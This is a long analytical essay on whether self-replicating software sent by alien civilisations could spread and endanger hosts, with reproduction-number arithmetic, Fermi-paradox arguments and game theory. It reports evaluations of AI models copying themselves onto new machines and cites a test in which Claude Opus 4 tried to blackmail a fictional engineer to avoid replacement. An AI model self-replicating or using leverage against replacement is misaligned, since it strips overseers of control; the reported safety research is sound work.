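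Conficker lasted much longer. It appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it used, and infected millions of Windows computers. In 2009 a group of companies and researchers blocked the internet addresses it was meant to receive instructions from. This left it without a controller, and its makers lost interest, but nearly a million machines still carried it unnoticed in 2015. It seems to have declined more because old Windows computers were gradually replaced than because of clean-up campaigns.

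### AI systems that copy themselves

An ordinary worm can use only the routes and machines its author planned for, whereas an AI model might work out new ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on simplified versions of the tasks self-replication would require, such as obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 such tasks, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

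*SOCK* (Chavarria, Raizada and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as self-replicating only if its copies persist and work in different computing environments. Staying on rented machines also takes money. *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, Albeu's Albanian-language account of TechCrunch reporting, describes payment and identity checks as serious obstacles to an AI without human help.

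In May 2026 the American group Palisade Research tested the whole sequence on computers with planted flaws. Min (2026) reports in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B made a working copy of itself in 33 per cent of attempts, and a larger Qwen model did so in 19 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent, but it installed Qwen rather than itself because its own weights are not public. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread across computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less success against a company with even moderate monitoring.

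A high success rate at one stage doesn't mean the whole sequence will usually succeed. Import AI (2026) describes an AI worm that found flaws about 80 per cent of the time, exploited them 53 per cent of the time and, with help from ready-made tools, copied itself 88 per cent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 37 per cent.

The most relevant results for a program on unfamiliar hardware come from the AI company Anthropic. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate replication steps but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models, starting with GLM-5.2, completed the sequence, though The Straits Times' *AI models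 may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that the researchers had removed some of the security steps.

Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* reports that 15 television boxes, costing about $55 each, jointly ran a model with 26 billion parameters. In a separate test on a virtual network, one model spread another to all eight available machines in four of five runs. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the work was interesting but had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

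Hein and Baxter assumed in 2018 that a pre-trained AI would achieve almost nothing in surroundings unlike its training data. The model's success on eight of the nine devices suggests that they were too pessimistic about moderate differences. But humans made all nine devices, and the model had learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about how computers work. Every one of these programs, from Creeper onward, has run on machines built by the civilisation that wrote it.

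## How copies would spread from one civilisation to the next

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. For a software probe, the reproduction number R is the average number of new hosts to which each occupied host spreads the software. The software dies out if R is below 1, and the number of copies can keep growing only if R is above 1.

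R is a product of five factors:

R = N × h × d × r × t

N is the number of targets the copies reach, and h is the chance that a target has a listening host. The other three terms are the chances that such a host decodes the message (d), runs the program (r), and then loses or lends a transmitter (t).

### A line that dies out

Suppose the copies reach a million planetary systems, one in 100,000 has a listening host, and each of the last three steps succeeds one time in ten. The copies then reach ten listening hosts, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a sender. R is 0.01, so a hundred occupied hosts would produce only one more between them.

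R would have to rise more than a hundredfold to exceed 1. It would reach 1 if one system in 1,000 had hosts, or if there were 100 million targets. Raising the chance of success at each of the last three steps from 10 to 47 per cent would also be enough, and this may take the least energy, since a better primer adds little to the length of the message. At the local density Ellery gives, 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, a million stars lie within about 390 light-years and 100 million within about 1,800, so signalling to the larger number would take some 2,000 times the energy.

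An R slightly above 1 would probably not be enough to keep the copies spreading, because neighbouring hosts share targets. A new host 195 light-years from the old one would share 63 per cent of its million target stars with it. Even with an R of 2, ordinary random variation would end a line that starts from a single host about one time in five.

The example also assumes a generous value for h. Turchin thinks a civilisation is vulnerable only between building its first radio telescopes and creating its own AI, which may take just a few decades. In *dont blink*, Koberlein describes a 2025 paper in which Michael Garrett argues that fast-changing technology could shorten the period in which one civilisation can detect another to a decade or two. Suppose that every star produced one civilisation in ten billion years, and that each was vulnerable for 50 years. A brief transmission would then find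 a suitable host at only one star in 200 million. To reach the example's one in 100,000, the sender would have to keep a beam on every target for about 100,000 years. Covering a million targets this way would take a million dishes and roughly a tenth of the power humanity now uses.

Most stars presumably never produce a civilisation. *The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics* argues that complex life needs all three together for hundreds of millions of years, and estimates that the galaxy has fewer than 20,000 communicating civilisations, possibly fewer than 0.0004. Even 20,000 among 100 billion stars would be one in five million, 50 times rarer than in the example. *A Statistical Approach to Illustrate the Challenge of Astrobiology for Public Outreach* calculates an average distance of 1,586 light-years between living civilisations, so a sender with a range of 390 light-years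 would usually reach nobody. These numbers depend on factors that nobody has measured, and some of the pessimism may be unjustified. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* disputes a well-known argument that human-like life is exceedingly rare, partly because that argument treats the evolution of the biosphere as independent of that of its star.

### How long a signal can wait and still beat a craft

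A signal covers a distance D in a time D/c, where c is the speed of light, but then achieves nothing until somebody can receive it. Call that wait W. A von Neumann probe travelling at speed v arrives after D/v and doesn't need a host. The signal therefore gets established first only if

D/c + W < D/v, which means W < D(1/v − 1/c)

The table gives the longest wait, in years, at which the signal still arrives first. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away.

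| Distance | Craft at 0.1 c | Craft at 0.5 c | Craft at 0.99 c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 light-years | 900 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,586 light-years | 14,000 | 1,600 | 16 |
| 2.5 million light-years | 22 million | 2.5 million | 25,000 |
| 100 million light-years | 900 million | 100 million | 1 million |

If a signal and a craft had both left a star 100 light-years away in the year 900, with the craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, the signal would have reached Earth in 1000 and the craft in 1900. Earth had no radio telescope at either date. The 900-year difference is short compared with the time it can take for a civilisation to develop one.

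The craft would take much longer if it had to stop and reproduce on the way. *Picogram-Scale Interstellar Probes via Bioinspired Engineering* gives the generation time of Freitas's self-reproducing probe as about 1,000 years. If such probes copied themselves every 5 light-years, they would take about 20,000 years to cover 100 light-years, so the signal would still be faster even with a delay of nearly that long. But a sender interested in one particular star could send a probe there directly.

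Over intergalactic distances, a signal has a much better chance of beating a spacecraft. Its lead over the craft grows in proportion to the distance, and the wait for a listener is likely to be shorter because the target is a whole galaxy. In an earlier version of his argument, Turchin points out that a civilisation in Andromeda could signal to all 100 billion stars of our galaxy at once, while every spaceship would cost billions. If a new listening civilisation appeared in the target galaxy every million years (again an invented figure), a signal from Andromeda would usually beat a craft travelling at half the speed of light. To beat a craft travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light, the signal would have to come from a galaxy about 100 million light-years away.

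This is the main reason Turchin expects software to travel mostly between galaxies, and von Neumann probes to do better within them. He adds that the emptiness between galaxies is bad for starships, that a sender can aim at an entire galaxy, and that the expansion of the universe increases the energy a craft needs. He also says that dust inside a galaxy slows signals. This argument is weak, because dust dims visible light but hardly affects radio.

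### Turchin's two sets of conditions

Turchin describes two situations that would favour software over spacecraft. In one, nobody can travel between the stars, and many civilisations in our galaxy try to influence one another by radio, using AI that is above human level but not superintelligent. He compares this to a galactic internet with viruses. The length of the wait would hardly matter because there would be no spacecraft to compete with, but R would still have to exceed 1.

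In the other scenario, AI is powerful, craft travel at a tenth to half the speed of light, and galaxy-sized civilisations lie about 100 million light-years apart. They use galaxy-scale engineering to send a fairly small seed AI. The table shows that the signal could then wait 100 million to 900 million years. With the 100-metre dishes assumed earlier, sending 100 bits a second that far would take about 10¹⁷ watts, a little less than all the sunlight that falls on Earth. A civilisation that controlled a galaxy could easily supply that much power.

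Turchin suggests that a civilisation might send messages by varying the brightness of its galaxy's nucleus, but he admits that one able to do that might also build a ship that flies at nearly the speed of light. If such ships are possible, he accepts that the signals are pointless, because the senders would arrive almost as soon as their signals. His second set of conditions therefore requires a civilisation that can re-engineer a galaxy but can't build a ship that exceeds half the speed of light. That combination seems unlikely, though nobody knows enough about intergalactic travel to rule it out.

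New civilisations would have to appear often, or too much time would pass before one received the signal. But if many of them became senders, the nearest sender would be close by, and its craft would arrive soon after its signal. Turchin concludes that most young civilisations would have to die out before they became senders. Receiving such a signal would then be evidence that civilisations at Earth's stage usually go extinct.

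### Gwern's objection

The pseudonymous writer Gwern raised a simpler problem in the LessWrong discussion of Turchin's essay. Gwern argued that the software can spread only to inhabited star systems, and we know of only one, whereas a von Neumann probe can use almost any.

Turchin replied that signals are twice as effective for conquering space, because craft travelling at 0.8 of the speed of light fill only 0.8³, or about half, of the volume that signals reach in the same time. The calculation is right about volume, but it leaves out the share of systems that each method can use. If one system in 100,000 has a host, craft can use about 50,000 times as many systems as software can, despite reaching a smaller volume. The numbers would be equal only if craft travelled at about 2 per cent of the speed of light.

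Turchin compares the sender to a fraudster who is content to succeed with one victim in a hundred. The sender needs only a few outposts in another galaxy, because each can then build spacecraft and take the systems around it. On this view a single host in a galaxy could be enough, and a sender with both methods could use software as an advance party for its craft. However, a signal that arrives before the craft would also warn any rival capable of defending itself. The advance party also gains less if the craft are faster. At 0.8 of the speed of light, the craft have yet to reach about half the volume that the signal has reached, but at 0.99 they have yet to reach only 3 per cent of it.

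Gurzadyan proposed using the two methods in the opposite order. Self-replicating machines would first spread through the galaxy at a thousandth of the speed of light, taking about 3,000 years to reach the nearest star and 30 million to cross the galaxy, not counting the time they need to reproduce. Living things could then routinely travel as programs between stations already in place. This would remove the need for hosts, and therefore for the primer and the bait. But the programs would run on their makers' own computers, so they would not be software probes.

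### Whether copied messages would outnumber all others

Turchin argues that any message we receive from space is likely to be self-replicating. A program that has taken over a civilisation would use most of the available energy to send copies of itself, much as an organism devotes a large share of its resources to reproduction. Earth spends less than a million dollars on METI, about one hundred-millionth of its resources, and he doubts that more advanced civilisations would spend a much larger share. He concludes that an occupied civilisation would send about ten million times as many signals as a healthy one. If the galaxy had ten million healthy civilisations and one occupied one, a signal would be equally likely to come from the occupied civilisation or from a healthy one.

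Turchin's figures are not quite consistent. If Earth spends one hundred-millionth of its resources on sending, his factor of ten million means that the other civilisation spends a tenth of its resources, not "most" of them. The earlier version has a similar error. It compares "tens of percent" with one millionth and gives the ratio as a million, when it is a few hundred thousand. The millionth was also Earth's spending on listening for signals, not on sending them.

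An error of a factor of ten would make little difference if the rest of the argument held, but the comparison depends heavily on Earth's tiny METI budget, which is a poor guide to civilisations that want to be heard. If healthy civilisations devoted 1 per cent of their resources to sending a library to other stars, an occupied one that devoted 10 per cent would send only ten times as much.

The argument also assumes many occupied civilisations, or at least one in ten million. Turchin's claim that a single launch is enough for the process to sweep through the universe holds only if R, the average number of new hosts each host produces, is above 1. If R is 0.01, a hundred launches that each take one host produce a total of about 101 hosts, only about one of which comes from replication. Natural selection can favour the messages that spread best, but it can't make any of them spread well enough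 to survive.

Turchin estimates how much time selection would have had. If civilisations are 100 million light-years apart and the first appeared about 5 billion years ago, there has been time for 50 replication cycles. This leaves out the wait for hosts, and an average wait of 100 million years would cut the number to 25. With an R of 1.1, 50 cycles would turn one host into about 117. With an R of 2 they would give about 10¹⁵, but a sphere with a radius of 5 billion light-years has room for only about half a million civilisations at that spacing. The line would run out of hosts within reach long before the fiftieth cycle, and it would grow only at the edge of the region it had already filled.

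Effective selection would also produce strong signals, because astronomers find those more often and more hosts would copy them. Turchin notes that we might then see many different signals from different sources, but that we do not see them.

### The Hart and Tipler argument

The best-known argument from the absence of aliens concerns spacecraft. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart started from the fact that there are no extraterrestrials on Earth. As Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) explains, he calculated that explorers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years. Ellery lists the explanations that Hart considered: interstellar travel is impossible, everyone who could come has chosen not to, they haven't had time to arrive, or they came in the past and left no evidence. Hart found all of these unconvincing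 and concluded that there was nobody to come. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler extended the argument to von Neumann probes, which need only one launch, in a paper called *Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist*.

According to Wiley, estimates of the time such probes would need to fill the galaxy range from 4 million to 300 million years, which is short compared with the galaxy's age of over 10 billion years. He multiplies guesses about how many societies have existed and how many of them launched probes, and gets between 100 and 100 billion probes in our solar system today. He regards the absurdity of that result as a measure of how serious the problem is.

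By itself, the argument has little force against software. The absence of von Neumann probes is evidence about the solar system's whole history, but a software probe could have done nothing here before people had computers. Its signals could have reached Earth many times before then without leaving a trace.

Turchin's answer to Gwern is that the software would gain outposts, which make it worthwhile for the sender. But if those outposts build spacecraft, the craft should have arrived here long ago, as Hart and Tipler argued, so the software's absence would be much easier to notice. Turchin accepts this consequence for our own galaxy, where he thinks the absence of such craft means that there are no software attacks either.

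That assumes the craft are absent. Ellery notes that nobody has mapped the solar system in enough detail to rule out small probes. Astronomers have photographed the Moon at half a metre per pixel, but finding person-sized objects among the 10,000 or so most promising asteroids would require images at about ten centimetres per pixel.

### Limits on the spread of replicators

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that wise civilisations would not build self-replicating probes, because mutated copies might threaten their makers. Wiley counters that engineers can make copying extremely reliable. Sagan and Newman also thought settlement would spread more like slow diffusion than a purposeful wave.

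Geoffrey Landis developed an explanation of this second kind in 1998. In his model, each new colony has a fixed chance of wanting to found others, which he set at one in three, and can reach only about five neighbouring stars. Below a critical chance, the spread always stops because colonies that don't want to expand surround those that do. Above it, the spread can go on forever but leaves empty pockets, and Earth might be in one. When Wiley ran the model with six neighbours, the spread stopped, even though each colony had an average of nearly two expansionist neighbours besides the one that founded it. Here too, neighbouring colonies can reach some of the same stars, so an average above 1 did not guarantee growth.

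Wiley then allowed colonies to die, which opened gaps in the surrounding shell, and to change their minds about expanding. With either change the spread could reach every site, provided that colonies lived long enough, and with both it did so faster. Landis's barrier would matter even less for software, because a host that ignores a radio signal doesn't stop it from travelling on to the next star. A host that refuses to run the program may also reconsider centuries later if it has kept a recording.

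Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, suggests a more general limit. In 1926 Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who publish n papers falls roughly as 1/n², so about 60 per cent publish one paper, 15 per cent publish two and 0.6 per cent publish ten. Peacock proposes that the number of species that survive n existential threats falls similarly, so very few last long enough to become noticeable across the galaxy. He thinks the same would apply to von Neumann probes, which could in principle multiply exponentially but would face one hazard after another. He says the idea needs more study.

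Hazards that destroy most replicators would not necessarily stop them from spreading. Suppose a line of probes doubles in every generation, but only a fraction 0.6/n² of its members survive n generations of hazards. After 50 generations, the hazards leave about one probe in 4,000, but the doubling has produced 10¹⁵, so over 200 billion remain. Exponential growth always outpaces a loss of this kind. To stop a line, hazards have to reduce the average number of new copies each copy produces to below 1, or strike every copy at once. Striking every copy at once is more plausible for software than for species, since exact copies share every flaw and a defence that one host discovered would work against all of them. But hosts would have to pass the discovery on, and a warning travels no faster than the copies.

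### From one galaxy to the universe

Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the argument to the whole universe. His model has three quantities: the rate at which galaxies start a wave of replicators, the speed of the waves, and the earliest date at which one can start. The fraction of galaxies filled by now is

f = 1 − e^(−X)

where X is the average number of waves that should have reached a galaxy, including any that began there. Half the universe is full when X is 0.69, and 99.9 per cent when X is 6.9, so a tenfold increase in the rate takes the universe from half full to almost completely full. For waves at a tenth of the speed of light that could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, the halfway point needs only one galaxy in a million to have started one. For waves at nearly the speed of light, it needs one in a billion.

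Kipping deliberately leaves the mechanism open, but his waves never stop to wait for a host. Software would have to, so although it travels at the speed of light, it would spread more slowly than the waves in the last case. If it took as long to find each host as it took to travel there, its average speed would be half that of light. The volume it reached would fall to an eighth, and about one galaxy in 125 million would have to launch it. That is still a very small fraction, but it assumes that R is well above 1. With an R of 0.01, there would be no wave.

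Living in an unfilled region might also tell us less than it seems to, because nobody could observe the universe from a region where replicators had prevented life. Kipping examines this effect under two philosophical assumptions about observers. The self-sampling assumption treats us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist. They all live in unfilled regions, so our being in one is no evidence about how full the rest of the universe is. The self-indication assumption favours possible universes with more observers. If civilisations arise in proportion to the rate at which waves start, a higher rate means more civilisations but less room for them. The number of observers is then greatest when X is 1 and the universe is 63 per cent full. Kipping stresses that no theory of such reasoning is generally accepted. His calculation would also need changing for software without craft,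 because such software would leave uninhabited planets free to produce new observers.

### What the radio searches have ruled out

For software that stays in its hosts' computers, the relevant evidence is that astronomers have found no signals in sixty-odd years of searching. This sets only a loose limit on how many hosts could be transmitting. Ellery cites a calculation by Claudio Grimaldi and Geoffrey Marcy that, with 90 per cent probability, no more than about 100 undiscovered signals as powerful as the Arecibo telescope's are crossing Earth from within 1,000 light-years. Dozens of occupied hosts could therefore be transmitting undetected within that distance.

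The evidence is stronger against senders like those Turchin describes. A program that spent a tenth of a civilisation's resources on being noticed would send a signal far brighter than Arecibo's, and astronomers regularly see natural sources billions of light-years away. A sender might make its signal faint so that only hosts with good computers could find it, but it would then reach fewer hosts, which would lower its R.

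## How dangerous receiving such software would be

The argument that a program from space could be dangerous has five premises.

1. Other civilisations exist, and their transmissions can reach Earth.
2. Some of them transmit programs.
3. Programs that get their hosts to send copies onward make up a large share of those that arrive.
4. Such a program may take resources that its hosts need, or attack them before they can stop it.
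5. Once people have the program, somebody will run it.

Turchin accepts all five. In an earlier draft of his article, *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, he put the probability of such an attack at about 1 per cent, without giving a time period, and thought it would almost surely end in human extinction. In the published version, he gives no figure and allows that the risk "may be regarded as minor" because an attack would require an unlikely combination of conditions.

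### Whether there is anything to receive

Astronomers have no evidence that anyone exists to send a program. Turchin replies that even if Earth is most probably the only inhabited planet, the small chance that it isn't dominates the analysis. The risk does lie in that case, but its low probability still lowers the risk. If there is a one in a hundred chance of a sender within range, every later estimate of the risk has to be divided by a hundred.

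A signal might also contain no program to run. In *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026), Michael Garrett, who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics, distinguishes a plain tone from a modulated signal that carries information. The Wow! signal, which a telescope in Ohio picked up in 1977, contained no detectable information. Astronomers also look for the waste heat of alien industry and its traces in planets' atmospheres (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022, *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program*), but finding either would not give anyone a program.

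Turchin suggests that a civilisation might send such software to explore, to remove future competitors, to prepare a base for its spacecraft, or to live forever. If a person's memories fill 2.5 gigabytes, a figure he takes from Carrigan, 2.5 exabytes would hold the memories of a billion people. A sender who wanted only to remove competitors wouldn't need software. Turchin imagines one recommending the compression of ten kilograms of plutonium as a new source of energy, with consequences for the whole planet. He thinks such messages would be rarer than self-replicating ones, because a destroyed planet can't pass them on. A determined sender could still broadcast them itself.

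### What a program could take from its hosts

The expectation that most arriving programs would be self-replicating assumes a reproduction number above 1, which nobody has shown. If the number is below 1, most programs come straight from their makers, so the danger depends on what those makers are like. Carl Sagan believed that a species able to spend so much energy on signalling for so long must be peaceful. The physicist Alexander Panov suggested that most civilisations become more humane as they develop. Turchin answers that a civilisation can cooperate internally and still harm others, just as a fox's cells cooperate with one another while the fox eats mice. He adds that one exception among many kind civilisations would be enough to create the danger.

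A program could send out copies of itself without ruining its hosts. Over the radio link described earlier, sending a gigabyte once to each of the million nearest stars would take a little less electricity than the world generates in a year, or less than 1 per cent of the supply if spread over a century. Turchin expects a program to use far more energy, because the most powerful transmitter would take all the matter in the solar system and all the Sun's energy. He also considers a milder program that builds its transmitter beyond the orbit of Pluto and leaves people alone. But its hosts might later develop weapons that could destroy the transmitter, so he thinks selection would favour programs that get rid of their hosts.

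Selection could also work against programs that destroy their hosts, because a program that does so and then fails to run their industry sends no further copies of itself. The danger therefore depends heavily on how capable the program is.

Shostak doubts that aliens would want anything from us. In *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet* (2018), he compares the idea to modern humans threatening Neanderthals with nuclear war unless they wash our cars. This is a good argument against stories in which aliens blackmail us for services, but a weaker one against self-replicating software, which would use Earth's energy and transmitters because they are somewhere its makers have not reached.

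How much to worry about SETI today depends mostly on whether alien senders exist and whether they send programs, and there is no evidence for either. The arrival of a program would settle both questions. Most of the remaining doubt would then be about the program's purpose and abilities, since somebody would probably run it.

### The period of vulnerability

In Turchin's account, a civilisation is vulnerable from the time it builds its first radio telescopes until it develops its own advanced AI, which could recognise an attack.

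The dangerous period probably starts later than the first radio telescopes. If a program had arrived in 1932, when Karl Jansky was detecting the first radio waves from space, people would have had decades to study it before they had a machine that could run it. In his draft, Turchin also estimates a 1 in 5,000 chance that humanity's vulnerable decades fall within the million years between the arrival of a signal from Andromeda and the arrival of the sender's craft, if the signal could have come at any time in Earth's five billion years. But he assumes a distance of two million light-years and craft travelling at half the speed of light, which would give a gap of two million years and a chance of 1 in 2,500.

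The AI systems of 2026 have not clearly ended the period, and in some ways they make Earth a better host. They could help people decipher a primer and build an emulator, which would leave less time to reconsider. The data centres that run them are also what an arriving AI would need. To guard against an arriving program, they would have to understand it, though it may be far more capable than they are, and their makers cannot yet fully rely on them. Cooper cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced.

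No level of ability clearly makes a civilisation safe. Turchin admits that humanity's future AI might fall victim to an alien AI with a head start of millions of years. If so, a civilisation's own AI would protect it only from weaker programs.

When the security expert Bruce Schneier posted Hippke and Learned's paper on his blog, Schneier on Security, his only comment was "I think we're more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs." Cooper likewise calls human-built AI a far more real and immediate risk. This is a sound reason to spend more effort on AI than on SETI, but it doesn't make a program from space any safer to run.

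### Many groups with the same message

A message would probably spread beyond the few people who first received it. *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'* (Boyle, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the International Academy of Astronautics revised its rules for announcing a detection. Under the revised rules, a discovery should be disclosed soon after astronomers have verified it (Cooper, 2026, *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*). Anyone who knew where to look could also record the signal directly. Wright and colleagues estimate that a receiver built for one known signal would cost between tens of thousands and millions of dollars, and that engineers could adapt many existing satellite dishes. Turchin thinks private dishes one to three metres across might be enough. A 3-metre dish collects only about a thousandth as much power as a 100-metre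 one, so the signal would have to be strong.

A group could have the program but lack the computers to run it at a useful speed. In the earlier example, all 10,000 groups were able to run the program, and at least one almost certainly did. If only 100 groups could afford the computers, and each still had a one in a thousand chance of running it, the chance that none of them did would be about 90 per cent. That chance would fall as computers became cheaper and more groups could afford them.

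Governments could afford the computers, and rivalry with other states would give them a stronger motive than curiosity. In *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik*, Wisian (2020), a retired major general, summarises a paper he wrote with the anthropologist John Traphagan about states fighting for sole access to an alien message. He assumes that only about a dozen sites in the world could handle interstellar communication. Coalition forces targeted far more sites for destruction in Iraq, so a superpower might think it could cut off everyone else's access and keep its own. Wisian thinks this could start the first world war fought purely over information.

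Wright and colleagues reply that the scenario requires very specific conditions. The signal would have to be strong enough to carry a great deal of information but so weak that only the largest telescopes could read it. It would also have to contain physics that is new to us, yet simple enough to turn quickly into a weapon. They point out that medieval scholars could have done nothing with a textbook on nuclear weapons. A conversation with the senders would be slow, because exchanging a question and answer with even the nearest star would take more than eight years, and most SETI targets are at least 200 light-years away. They conclude that a monopoly is highly unlikely and that the real danger comes from leaders who believe one is possible.

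A software probe would avoid two of these difficulties, because it could explain what its hosts didn't understand and answer their questions without a delay of years. Wright and colleagues allow that advanced AI might be an exception to their argument about useless knowledge. But their point that many people could receive the signal still holds, and it makes Turchin's worry more serious, because he fears what many countries would do if they all had the message. Wisian's concern is what one country would do to keep it to itself.

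Suppose two countries have the same program. Each believes that once anyone runs it, there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that otherwise it gives its users great power. On an invented scale, a catastrophe counts as −100, being the only country without the program's help as −20, being the only one with it as +10, and equality as 0. If its rival holds back, a country that runs the program can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it does better to hold back too. If its rival runs it, the country faces the risk of catastrophe either way, and can expect −28 if it holds back and −10 if it joins in. Both countries would prefer that nobody ran the program, but each does better to run it if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 19 chance that its rival will, so a little distrust is enough to make both run it.

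States don't always act this way. Wright and colleagues argue that governments also want prestige, which they would lose by hiding such a major discovery. They cite ITER, the fusion project in which the United States, China and others have agreed by treaty to share their results. This precedent gives some hope that states wouldn't hoard the software, but sharing a program that is dangerous for anyone to run increases the number of people who could run it. Companies may compete too, and *Beyond The Beacon* (Cowing 2026) discusses corporate rivalry alongside rivalry between states.

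### Barnett's estimate and the replies

Matthew Barnett, who writes about long-term risks, is one of the few people who have tried to quantify the danger. He starts from a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues, in which some civilisations expand rapidly and fill the space around them. Their signals travel faster than their craft, and Barnett thinks that the chance to take over civilisations the signals reach first would justify constant broadcasting.

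Barnett also gives reasons for doubt. The craft may travel so fast that they arrive soon after the signals. Civilisations that large should be visible in the sky, and a sender with a tiny fraction of a galaxy's energy could make a beacon that nobody would overlook. He suggests that a sender might design its message so that only civilisations advanced enough to run it can detect it, but concedes that this may look like an attempt to save the theory from the evidence.

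Barnett gives a 99 per cent chance that at least one of these doubts makes the risk minimal. If none does, he puts the chance that SETI directly causes human extinction in the next thousand years at 10 to 20 per cent. This makes the overall risk 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, an estimate he calls "highly non-robust" and which depends almost entirely on the 99 per cent. No observation so far can show whether that figure should instead be 90 per cent, which would make the risk 1 to 2 per cent, or 99.9 per cent, which would make it 0.01 to 0.02 per cent.

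Several critics replied that no sender could tailor a message to minds it had never met. One of them listed six obstacles and guessed the chance of overcoming each with a message aimed at a particular civilisation, while warning that the figures were mostly meaningless:

- writing code that human machines would execute (1 per cent)
- coping with the variety of computer designs (10 per cent)
- getting every bit through intact (1 per cent)
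- finding enough computing power on arrival (1 per cent)
- fitting a capable AI into the message (100 per cent)
- succeeding before people notice and switch off the telescope (10 per cent)

Together, these guesses give a chance of 1 in 100 million. But an invitation avoids the first two obstacles, and repetition can overcome the third. Without those three, the remaining guesses give a chance of 1 in 1,000. The reply is therefore very strong against a break-in but much weaker against an invitation.

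Another critic argued that very few messages would be both dangerous enough to kill us and crude enough for a panel of experts to catch, because a weak program would do little harm and a mind vastly superior to ours would get past any panel. This is mainly an argument against relying on experts. It gives no reason to think the superior program is unlikely, and if anything it makes receiving one look more dangerous.

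The strongest reply is that aliens able to do all this could have come here already. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a version of this argument in a comment on Turchin's essay. He argued that a civilisation with an almost omnipotent AI would spread at practically the speed of light and would have no use for deceptive messages. Turchin objected that this would count against every kind of SETI, not just the dangerous kind. That is true, but it is no reason to reject the argument. If Yudkowsky is right, astronomers will probably never find a message from such a civilisation, so there will be no software from it to run. However, his argument requires both an extremely capable AI and nearly perfect spacecraft, so it doesn't rule out senders who are less advanced or much farther away.

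### What SETI researchers think

Shostak told Turchin that he was aware of the risk but didn't regard it as serious. In his 2018 article, he expects a real message to be about as understandable to us as a digital television signal would have been to the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi. The comparison is a little unfair, since broadcasters don't design television signals to teach strangers how to read them. Shostak worries more about aliens sharing knowledge in good faith. If they sent us knowledge a thousand years ahead of ours, a physicist who had spent a career on the structure of matter might lose all sense of purpose, and society might stop trying to discover things for itself.

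According to Turchin, the astronomer Alan Penny accepted that listening for alien signals might be dangerous but saw no reason to stop, because nobody can determine the probability of harm. But that probability could be high, and the probability of a benefit is also unknown, so this uncertainty is a weak argument for either listening or stopping.

Garrett, who is also vice-chair of the International Academy of Astronautics' SETI committee, took the danger more seriously in January 2026. "I think the concern is legitimate," he told Cooper, adding that even a quarantined program would probably always have some chance of making outside connections. But he doesn't think SETI is dangerous. Cooper agrees and compares the risk to that of crossing a road, which is safe enough for careful people even though a reckless driver might hit them. Cooper's "small risk" is only a judgement, though, with no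 equivalent of road accident figures to support it.

### When running the program could be worth the risk

A friendly program could be very valuable. Sagan often spoke of an *Encyclopaedia Galactica*, a store of knowledge from many worlds, and Garrett imagines a civilisation sending a language model that would give us "huge insight into their world". Turchin adds that a sender could warn us about an experiment that had destroyed other planets, though it might invent such a warning to keep us away from a useful technology. Hippke and Learned argued that nobody can make a complex message completely safe, but they still thought the potential benefits outweighed the risks and favoured reading it.

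Turchin's strongest case for running a program concerns a civilisation in desperate trouble. If it has a 1 per cent chance of surviving on its own, and the program is equally likely to save or destroy it, running the program raises its chance of survival to 50 per cent.

If the program is certain either to save a civilisation or to kill it, the civilisation should run it whenever the chance of being saved is higher than its chance of surviving alone. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a civilisation with a better than even chance of surviving alone should therefore not run it. For example, running the program would cut a 90 per cent chance of survival to 50 per cent.

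The equal odds are the most doubtful part of the example. They are consistent with Turchin's own estimate that an occupied civilisation sends ten million times as many signals as a healthy one only if one civilisation in ten million is occupied and every healthy one sends something that would save us. The chance that a program is friendly falls to about 9 per cent if one civilisation in a million is occupied, and to about 0.01 per cent if one in a thousand is.

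| Chance of surviving alone | Chance that the program saves | Survival chance after running it is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 50 |
| 1% | 9% | 9 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.56 |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1 |

A program might also do nothing at all. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of saving the civilisation, a 1 per cent chance of killing it and a 98 per cent chance of having no effect. Running it still improves the civilisation's chance of survival only if that chance is otherwise below 50 per cent, because the threshold depends only on the relative chances of saving and killing. But a civilisation with a 1 per cent chance of survival would now raise it to only about 2 per cent.

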